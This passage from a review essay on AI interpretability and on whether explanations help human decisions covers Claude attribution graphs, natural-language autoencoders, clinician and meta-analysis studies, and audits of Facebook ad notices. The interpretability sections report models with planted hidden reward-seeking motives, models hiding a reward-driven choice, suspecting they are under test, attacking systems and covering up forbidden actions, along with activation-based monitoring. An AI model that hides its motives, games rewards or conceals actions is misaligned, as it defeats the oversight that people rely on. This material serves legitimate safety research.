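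These contests measure usefulness, and a faithful description could lose to a cheap detector. For faithfulness, researchers usually rely on a different test.

### Changing a feature and watching the answer

A circuit is supposed to explain how a model gets from one internal feature to the next, which a list of features does not do. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a circuit as a graph that shows how components of a network interact causally across layers to produce a behaviour. An attribution graph is a version of this for a single prompt. It estimates how much each internal feature contributed to later features and to the answer.

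Šekrst and Geld recount a well-known example. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and co-authors at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The attribution graph indicated that an internal feature for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. The graph was only a hypothesis, so the researchers tested it by replacing the Texas feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

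This is stronger evidence than a readable label because the prediction could easily have failed. If the model had only memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas with California should not have made it name California's capital.

But the graph describes Claude only indirectly, through a substitute called a cross-layer transcoder, which the researchers trained to imitate part of Claude's calculation using readable internal features. Rudin's objection to explaining one model with another applies here too. Šekrst and Geld think the intervention reduces this problem without removing it. Claude itself gave the answer "Sacramento", but the researchers had changed features that belonged to the substitute.

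The graphs also contain error terms, which stand for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. If one number in the original calculation is 10 and the readable features account for 7, an error term supplies the other 3. The totals then match on that prompt, but nobody knows what the 3 represents. The graph also takes as given which earlier words the model attended to, and doesn't explain why it attended to them. Lindsey and co-authors reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. Successful examples such as the Dallas question are therefore weak evidence of how well the method works on a prompt chosen at random.

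### More than one correct mechanism

Suppose a bank's system flags an application for review when two income checks disagree. It could compute this in at least two ways.

| First check | Second check | At least one passed | Both passed | Only the first passed | Only the second passed | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Pass | Fail | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
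| Fail | Pass | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fail | Fail | No | No | No | No | No |

A system can use either of two methods to flag cases where exactly one of two checks passed. One method flags a case if at least one check passed but not both. The other flags it if only the first passed or only the second did. Both methods always give the same result, so no test of inputs and outputs can show which one the system uses. A test of its internals might, because the methods use different intermediate values.

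Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the field's own criteria identify a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained networks on simple logical functions, keeping the networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and some circuits allowed more than one interpretation. Several algorithms passed tests of causal alignment, which check whether changing the network's internal values has the effects the algorithm predicts. A single algorithm could also match different parts of the network's activity.

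A successful intervention therefore shows that an explanation is compatible with the network, but a different explanation might also have passed. The networks in this experiment were tiny, and nobody can list all the candidate explanations for a large language model. Training on many tasks at once may reduce the number of compatible explanations, but someone would have to show this. Méloux, who also worked on the dead-salmon paper, and colleagues point to a framework that requires an explanation to meet several complementary criteria, which would at least rule out some alternatives.

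Two circuits can also differ because each is accurate for different inputs. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits derived from variants of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit found on one variant can describe the model's behaviour on another poorly. Researchers have usually looked for one circuit per task, assuming that the model handles all the examples alike. The paper instead groups examples that the model seems to process similarly, then looks for a circuit for each group. If a bank explained all its refusals with a single circuit, the explanation might be accurate for only some of them.

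In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire doubts that networks need untangling and argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars. The last layer of the image network that shaped the field had almost no readable neurons. After the architecture was changed, but not the size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If this holds for language models, researchers could study the network itself and avoid the errors of a substitute. They would still have to show that a neuron with an obvious meaning does what its label suggests.

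### Translating activity into text

Labels and graphs take experts a long time to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a method that describes an activation in ordinary English. It uses two modified copies of the language model under study:

1. The verbaliser receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it.
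2. The reconstructor receives only this text and tries to rebuild the activation.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and adjusts the reconstructor to bring it closer.

The measure of success is

1 − (error of the reconstruction) / (error of always guessing the average activation)

where both errors are average squared distances. A score of 0 is no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. The finished translators for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

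A good score doesn't show that the text is true. If the verbaliser gave every activation a serial number and the reconstructor had the list, the reconstruction would be perfect but the text would explain nothing. Šekrst and Geld's main objection is that a text can identify an activation without correctly describing what it does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require readable text. The text is readable because they first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. They concede that this introduces unknown biases. The translations were therefore plausible before any reward for matching the activation.

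They checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the translations, shuffling their parts and putting them into French. The reconstruction score fell only slightly, so most of the information is probably in the ordinary meaning of the words. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds a correction for chance, because even unrelated activations can resemble one another. If an unrelated pair typically has a similarity of 0.8, a reconstruction with a similarity of 0.9 has covered only half the distance from 0.8 to 1.

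The verbaliser may also guess from its own knowledge instead of using the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found results consistent with this in earlier methods of this type. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence against the simplest version of this worry, that the verbaliser just reproduces the text being processed. Three copies of a model, each altered to conceal a different secret word, processed the same text, but the translations of their activations differed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) translated the difference between an altered model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models it tested.

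### Editing a translation

Because the reconstructor turns text into activations, researchers can use it to intervene on the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The translation at the end of that line suggested a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". They edited the translation, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then reconstructed activations from the original and edited texts and added the difference to the model's real activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house", but the intervention succeeded only about half the time and some of the endings were garbled.

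Adding anything to do with mice might make a model write about mice, whether or not it had planned a rhyme. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but under the instructions even numbers would earn a reward, and the model almost always gave an even one without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and added the resulting difference to the model's internal state. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change. The researchers consider this evidence that the translation had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the change may have worked like an extra instruction, which would affect the answer whether the original state was a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output. The experiment was also fragile, and did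 not seem to work through the public version of the model.

Some claims in the translations are false. One translation from the poetry experiment quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the prompt. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims against the text the model had been reading, a substantial share were false, and more training did not reduce that share. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several neighbouring words. Deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy for verifying individual claims.

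Those checks are possible only for statements about the text, but the most interesting claims concern what the model has not written, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that translations indicated this suspicion on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers translated 50 points in each response and counted the whole response if any translation mentioned a test. If mentions occurred independently, a rate of only 0.6% per translation would produce the 26% figure.

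Comparisons between settings are more informative because both settings use the same counting rule. The measure fell or stayed level when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and it moved in the expected direction when they strengthened or weakened a pattern associated with being tested. Šekrst and Geld accept that something inside the model differs between tests and real use, but note that it could be a response to artificial-looking prompts, without any belief about being tested.

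The most convincing case relied on evidence from outside the network. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Translations of the model's internal states suggested that it was treating the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, looked for such examples and found them. The translations only needed to suggest where to look, because the training data could confirm or refute the guess.

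### Finding a planted motive

Auditing exercises test the same ability in cases where the answer is known. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would rate highly. Reward models are the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned 52 odd behaviours as a result. Four teams who did not know this received the model and a sample of its training data, and had to explain what was wrong with the model. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to trigger odd behaviour.

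The teams succeeded, but their success is weaker evidence that autoencoders can read a motive from a network. Anthropic later explained that such tools had helped auditors trace the strange behaviour back to the training data. In 2026 it therefore repeated the exercise without access to the training data, using a language model as the auditor and a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku as the target. The target's habits included putting chocolate into recipes. The auditor found the underlying motive 12% to 15% of the time with text translations and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

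The improvement is large, though the auditor still failed at least 85% of the time. It also had help that a real auditor might lack, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the translator on a layer where earlier work had already found the relevant internal feature. A translator trained on a later layer mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, after deciding that the old rules undervalued it. The change seems fair, but it favours the kind of evidence the new tool provides.

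### What the laboratories aim for now

The two leading companies in this research have become less ambitious about explaining networks completely. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and others at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for safety and measuring progress by results.

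Anthropic's team followed a year later. It had long aimed to break networks into readable components and describe how they interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team says it now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activity into text looks more tractable.

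Part of the reason is that chains of thought are becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic has also had to investigate cases in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

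The team continues to develop quicker ways of reading activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "Jacobian lens", which lists the concepts a model represents at a given layer. In their tests, it revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version did, though they describe the result as preliminary.

Anthropic already monitors models in use with tools that translate a model's activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The tools also take a lot of computation, since each activation takes hundreds of words to describe, and they require access to the model's internal numbers. Outsiders can examine the translators that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released for several open models, but they would need the company's cooperation to check even one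 translation for a closed commercial model.

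## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help people make better decisions. A bank could test whether explanations help by giving all its loan officers a model's recommendations, giving only half the officers explanations as well, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

### Two comparisons

Suppose officers judge 70% of applications correctly on their own, 78% when they see the model's recommendations, and 79% when they also see its reasons. Recommendations with explanations raise accuracy by 9 percentage points over no help, but the explanations add 1 point over the recommendations alone. Only the second comparison tests the explanations, because the 9 points include everything the officers gained by copying a good model.

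Studies that make the first comparison can report large gains. *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation from brain MRI* found that radiologists' accuracy rose from 74.6% to 90.6% when they received diagnoses from the language model DeepSeek-R1 together with its reasoning. This result can't show what the reasoning added, because the radiologists might have done just as well with the diagnoses alone.

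The order of the conditions can also skew a study's results. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that three radiologists raised their accuracy from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM heat maps. But they read the same 912 images first without the maps and then with them, so some of the gain could have come from seeing the images a second time.

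A good test also needs cases in which the model is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, so anything that persuaded people to follow it would have raised their accuracy. Such a study cannot detect over-reliance (following a system's output when it is wrong).

### Clinicians with a biased model

In a randomised study published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and co-authors tested explanations of both good and bad advice. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each clinician was given nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, the clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary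 disease was the cause.

The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% on the two vignettes that came without AI. Six of the other seven came with a model's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that rated pneumonia as very likely in patients aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well.

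| Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) | Predictions alone | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased models | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the standard model, clinicians who saw heat maps gained 1.5 points more than those who did not, but the two intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. With the biased models, the heat maps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. Even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about 4 points worse off than with no AI.

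The maps should have revealed the bias, because they highlighted features irrelevant to the diagnosis, such as low bone density in patients over 80. But Jabbour told the university that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". A bright patch over bone doesn't show that the model has estimated the patient's age. The clinician has to realise that the map marks the model's evidence and not the disease, decide that this evidence is irrelevant, and then ignore the prediction. Saporta and colleagues also found that heat maps often peak in the wrong place when the model's diagnosis is right, so a strange map is weak evidence of a wrong diagnosis. A clinician who rejects the prediction still has to make the diagnosis without help.

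The study used vignettes, which limits how far its results apply to hospitals. The clinicians could not examine the patient or order another test, and their mistakes harmed nobody. Half of the predictions they saw came from biased models, probably a much larger share than in normal use. They also had only a few cases in which to learn how the models behaved. A doctor who had seen a system repeatedly diagnose pneumonia in 85-year-olds might have become suspicious without a heat map.

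### The average gain

The meta-analysis *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies in which people had to choose between set answers, and makes both comparisons. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

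| Comparison | Participants | Effect size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| AI with explanations against AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If loan officers' scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an effect of 0.52 standard deviations would be a gain of about 5 points, and an effect of 0.09 would be a gain of less than 1 point.

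Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated the studies for risk of bias, based on factors such as how they assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. Studies with a higher risk of bias showed larger gains from explanations. The effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.28 in high-risk studies. Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

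The kind of explanation made no significant difference. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, explanations by similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, with wide intervals for the last two. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task may matter more than its type.

A small average effect can hide a larger change in behaviour. Suppose a bank's model is right on 80 of every 100 applications. Without explanations, its loan officers follow 80% of the correct recommendations and 60% of the wrong ones. Adding explanations that only make the recommendations more persuasive raises these figures to 90% and 80%.

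| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed | 64 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled | 8 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Applications judged correctly | 72 | 76 |

The officers' accuracy rises by 4 percentage points even though they correct half as many of the model's mistakes as before. If the model had been right only half the time, the same change in behaviour would have lowered their accuracy from 60% to 55%. So an improvement in accuracy doesn't show that people have learned to tell good recommendations from bad ones. To test that, researchers have to report separately what people do when the model is right and when it is wrong.

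### Learning from outcomes

A bank might also ask whether it needs both the officer and the model. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, which is a harder standard than either of Haag's. Across 106 experiments, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 (interval 0.53 to 0.74) but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether the AI gave explanations made no significant difference.

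Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more. In one set of experiments, people working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, the AI with 73%, and the two together with 69%. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

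If so, people might learn this judgement by finding out after each case who had been right. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) found that only 10 of the 74 papers in that meta-analysis had conditions with such feedback. They then reanalysed the results using the same hard standard.

| Conditions with explanations | Number of results | Effect compared with the better of person or AI | 95% interval |
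|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback on outcomes | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. This is plausible, because someone who sees an explanation and then the correct answer can gradually learn which reasons tend to accompany the AI's mistakes.

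The evidence for it is still thin. The interval for explanations with feedback includes zero, and the interval for the estimated difference between the two rows, 0.60, starts at zero. None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, though the pattern held when the researchers adjusted for 12 such differences one at a time. The −0.31 means that people who got explanations without feedback did worse with the AI than the better of the two, person or AI, did alone. That is common without explanations too, so the figure doesn't show that explanations made people do worse than they would have with unexplained AI.

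Loan officers are in a poor position to learn this way. A bank may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays, and it never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

### Experts reading scans

Medical imaging is one of the few fields with many tests on professionals. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. The review rated 60% of the studies at high risk of bias, largely because the samples were small. The median study had 10 clinicians.

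| What the study measured | Studies that measured it explicitly | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether clinicians found the explanations understandable | 33 | 76% |
| Trust or confidence | 33 | 73% |
| Usefulness in practice, mostly as clinicians rated it | 22 | 91% |
| Diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| Protection against following wrong predictions | 6 | 33% |

The 68% for diagnostic decisions overstates what explanations contribute, because it mixes the two comparisons. In one of the studies the review counts as positive, 35 neurosurgeons graded brain tumours from 25 MRI scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. Only the first increase was significant. The review records an increase from 82.5% to 88.5%, although the prediction accounts for 5.2 of those 6 points. Of the changes of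 mind that the heat maps prompted, 31% were for the worse.

Other relatively strong studies in the review were no more encouraging about heat maps. In a breast cancer study with 28 clinicians, adding more and more detail to the explanations lowered accuracy compared with the simplest version of the AI. In another study, 45 emergency department doctors did not change their diagnoses when they used AI with Grad-CAM maps on real patients' chest X-rays. Because the maps and predictions came together, the study could not separate their effects.

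Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which they left out of their main analysis because its explanations were made by hand. Heat maps did not reduce over-reliance, with or without added numerical details. In another study, researchers tracked doctors' eyes and found that the doctors paid no more attention to an explanation when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

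The review reports more promising results for explanations that make clinicians compare cases. Showing 16 clinicians similar past cases raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. A "judicial" design, which presents evidence for and against a diagnosis, improved the accuracy of 10 clinicians. These samples are small, and the strongest study of counterfactual images tested 118 people who were not medical experts. Haag's pooled results show no general advantage for examples or counterfactuals.

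Averages may also hide differences between individuals. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) asked nine sonographers and a doctor to estimate a fetus's age from ultrasound images. Each judged 65 images without help, 65 with a model's estimate, and 65 with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanations compared parts of the image with parts of images from the model's training data, much as a sonographer might say that a fetus looks like others at 30 weeks.

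The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying it. They also had not trained to estimate age by eye, as sonographers normally take measurements.

Some of the ten participants did better with explanations and some did worse. One participant's agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Those who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them had tended to improve. Nothing the researchers knew beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit.

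With ten participants, though, the study could only have detected a very strong predictor. Some of the rises and falls in accuracy must also be due to chance, because people's accuracy varies between sets of images. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice or fatigue could also have affected the results. Even so, the findings of Nicolson and colleagues give hospitals good reason to check how their own staff respond to explanations before relying on an average from elsewhere.

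### Explanations that language models write

Language models can explain a prediction in fluent prose, which people find easier to read than a heat map. In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations help students solve visual puzzles and logic questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for US law schools. In each puzzle, the student has to work out the missing panel in a grid of nine.

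In the first experiment, 27 students worked on each puzzle in three stages. Working alone, they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, either text or a heat map. Their confidence hardly changed when they saw the answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

Two more experiments compared separate groups of 20 students. The researchers chose the problems so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

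| What the students saw | Correct answers, visual puzzles | Correct answers, LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer | 53.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 57.0% | **72.5%** |
| Answer and heat map | 55.0% | not tested |
| Answer and human expert's explanation | not tested | 55.5% |
| Answer and the model's probability for each option | **60.5%** | 47.0% |

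On the puzzles, students who saw the written explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities. Written explanations did help on the LSAT questions, where students accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers, up from 62.5% with the answer alone, and corrected 47.5% of its mistakes, up from 27.5%.

The abstract of the paper's first version described a "Persuasion Paradox" in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. It also stated that, on the puzzles, showing probabilities led to significantly higher accuracy and error correction than explanations did. The revised version, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, is more cautious. It reports that on the puzzles nothing added to the AI's answer produced a significant further gain, and that differences in how often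 students corrected mistakes were not significant either. Its main conclusion is that different tasks need different kinds of support.

The revision fits the data better. Each group of 20 people made only 80 decisions on puzzles where the AI was wrong, so 16.2% and 37.5% represent just 13 and 30 corrections. The original significance test also covered all the groups at once, including students with no AI, so it could not show that one kind of support worked better than another.

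The LSAT result is much larger and is an exception to the small average that Haag found. But it comes from only ten questions and from students with a background in science and engineering. No group answered the LSAT questions without AI, so the experiment can't show whether students did better with the AI than they would have alone.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a written problem, whereas a reader has to translate a description of a visual puzzle back into shapes. They add that the probabilities may have failed to help on the LSAT because the model was often very confident in its wrong answers. But the two experiments also used different models and different explanations, so the results don't show which difference mattered.

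### When checking is cheaper than solving

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers an account that fits many of these results. People can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or check it, and they check when the likely benefit is worth the work. An explanation therefore reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier. Explanations in many earlier experiments did not. For example, checking an explanation of a reading-comprehension answer took about as much reading as answering the question.

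The researchers tested this with mazes, asking people which of four exits was the true one. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

| Maze | Size | Did the highlighted route reduce over-reliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 × 10 | No |
| Medium | 25 × 25 | No |
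| Hard | 50 × 50 | Yes |

The route saves hardly any work on an easy maze, which is quick to solve. It saves much more on a hard maze, because following the coloured line and looking for a wall is quicker than a long search. Under this account, people should also have improved on the medium mazes, but no improvement appeared, so the saving may have to be large before people's behaviour changes.

In further experiments, routes that were easier to follow reduced over-reliance more than harder ones, such as a written list of directions ("left, up, right"). People also over-relied less when they earned more for correct answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice about where to put effort, and that designers can influence it.

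The mazes were close to an ideal case because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw that proved it wrong, and finding the flaw required no expertise. Few real explanations have this property. An LSAT argument comes fairly close, because a reader can compare each step with the passage. A heat map of an X-ray lacks it, because the map can highlight the right area even when the diagnosis is wrong.

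The highlighted routes were arguments for an answer, and people could check them without knowing how the answer was reached. They did not explain a model, since there was no model. Similarly, a language model's argument for option B on an LSAT question can help a student who is able to check it, even if the model chose B for some other reason. So an explanation that helps people make decisions in these experiments may still be useless to someone who wants to know what the model computed.

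A loan officer who reads "income +2, missed payments −1.5" can check the applicant's file to see whether the payments were really missed. If the file shows that a payment arrived on time, the explanation has helped the officer find an error in the data. This is a much narrower benefit than better lending decisions in general, because the officer still can't tell from those numbers whether the applicant will repay.

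Designers can also try to make people think before they see the AI's reasons. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* distinguishes this approach, which encourages users to weigh the evidence themselves, from explaining the system. One version makes users wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance but also made people less willing to follow the AI when it was right. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

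## Do platforms' explanations to their users match what their systems do?

Facebook users can click "Why am I seeing this ad?" on an advertisement and read a short notice, and TikTok offers something similar for videos. Users see only the notice, whereas a loan officer can compare a stated reason with the applicant's file. But researchers have found ways to check some of these notices without access to the platform's model.

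### How an advertisement reaches a person

Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, divide the process on Facebook into three steps.

| Step | What happens | What Facebook showed the user |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | Facebook works out each person's attributes, such as "new parent", from what they do on and off the site | A preferences page that lists attributes |
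| Audience selection | The advertiser chooses the attributes people must have, or uploads a list of its customers' email addresses or phone numbers | The "Why am I seeing this?" notice |
| Matching | Each time someone is due to see an advertisement, an auction among the competing advertisers decides which one | Nothing |

Suppose a lender asks for people aged 25 to 40 who have recently moved house, and a million people qualify. A notice can report the lender's request accurately without explaining why the advertisement reached this person rather than others who qualified. The platform made that choice in the third step, partly by predicting who was likely to respond.

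### Buying advertisements to test the notices

Because advertisers know which audience they asked for, researchers can buy ads and check whether the notice shown to users includes the targeting criteria the researchers chose.

Andreou and colleagues gave 35 people, mostly co-workers and relatives, a browser extension that recorded 26,173 advertisements and their notices. The researchers then bought advertisements for holidays in Saarbrücken and Nice and aimed them at audiences that included these volunteers. To win the auctions, they bid €25 per thousand showings, when Facebook suggested €7 to €8. Of their 135 campaigns, 96 reached at least one volunteer, producing 254 notices for advertisements whose targeting the researchers knew.

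A typical notice had two parts. The first gave "one reason" for the advertisement, such as an interest in electronic music. The second said there "may be other reasons" and listed an age range, a gender and a place. The first part never contained more than one attribute, either in the researchers' own campaigns or in the other advertisements they collected. Yet 79 of the researchers' campaigns had required two or three attributes, and the volunteers who saw those advertisements had all the required attributes.

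Facebook seemed to choose the attribute by a fixed rule:

1. Demographic attributes came first, then interests, then membership of an advertiser's customer list, and behaviours last.
2. Among attributes of the same type, the notice showed the one that most Facebook users had.

For example, an advertisement aimed at people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million) produced a notice about video games. The second part of the rule held in all 52 notices used to test it. The first part has less support, because the ranking of customer lists above behaviours is based on four campaigns.

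This rule picks the least informative attribute. If 90% of users have one attribute and 1% have another, the rarer one is far more useful for explaining who saw the advertisement. Keeping the notice short can still be justified, because a long list might overwhelm the reader.

The rule also lets advertisers hide the attributes they are targeting. A lender looking for people interested in gambling could also require a much more common interest that most of them share, and the notice would then show only that one. Andreou and colleagues suggest adding an attribute that covers all two billion people who use Facebook on a mobile device. By their own ranking, this would work less well than they imply. Facebook classed attributes about mobile devices as behaviours, which rank last, so this one would hide only other behaviours, while a broad demographic attribute would hide much more.

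Advertisers could also exclude people with a given attribute. Andreou and colleagues did this in three campaigns, and the exclusion did not appear in any of the notices. A user could not have learned from a notice that a lender, for example, was excluding some group.

The notices also suggested choices that the advertiser had never made. In 65 campaigns the researchers specified no location, yet every notice suggested that they might want to reach people in the user's location. Andreou and colleagues call these notices misleading rather than incorrect because they used the words "may be". They doubt that Facebook intended to mislead anyone, and suspect that its software added the location automatically.

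The notices left out some of the most sensitive information that advertisers used. Data brokers, companies that collect personal information from sources such as voter records and shops, supplied 45% of the ready-made attributes that advertisers could choose in the United States, including income and net worth. When an advertiser used one of these attributes, the notice named the broker but not the attribute.

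Thirty-five acquaintances of the researchers can't represent Facebook's users. This hardly affects the main finding, because a single campaign targeted by two attributes, with a notice that disclosed only one, is enough to show that the notices weren't always complete.

The preferences page, which was supposed to explain the first step, had similar gaps. About 97% of its explanations were vague, typically telling users that they had liked a page related to an interest without naming that page. For 24 of the 35 volunteers, advertisers had used attributes that never appeared on the preferences page.

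### When the platform chooses the audience

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has since encouraged advertisers to let its software choose their audiences. An advertiser that uses Advantage+ audiences doesn't have to specify interests or demographics, and a model selects people who are likely to respond. If the advertiser specifies neither, an accurate account of the advertiser's choices contains almost no information.

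Castleman and Korolova (2024), in *Why am I Still Seeing This*, collected 3,868 Facebook advertisements and their notices from 201 people. For 67% of the local advertisements, such as those with a local phone number or the name of a town, the notice listed only broad facts like age, gender, language and a location of "United States".

Castleman and Korolova count such notices as unfaithful, since something must have directed a local advertisement to local people. If the advertiser gave Meta no narrower instructions, the notices may still be correct about the advertiser but omit Meta's own decision to show the advertisement to local people. The researchers could not tell which advertisements had used the new system, so they treat this explanation as likely but unproven.

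The researchers also tested whether users could act on what they learned. Meta lets people mark a topic "See less", and the researchers asked a random half of the participants to do this for either parenting or weight control. The figures below are the average share of advertisements that were about the topic, counting partly related ones as half.

| Topic and group | Before | One week after the request |
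|---|---|---|
| Parenting, marked "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no action | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, marked "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, no action | 2.9% | 16.1% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova conclude that the control is ineffective, but the data are too weak to show this. Only 74 people used the control, and each participant shared at most 22 advertisements, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. For both topics, the people who used the control fared better than those who did not. The rise in weight-control advertisements may come partly from the study itself, because the researchers asked participants who had seen none to visit the websites of companies such as WeightWatchers. The study does show that people who asked to see less of a topic kept seeing advertisements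 about it, usually with a notice that gave them no idea why.

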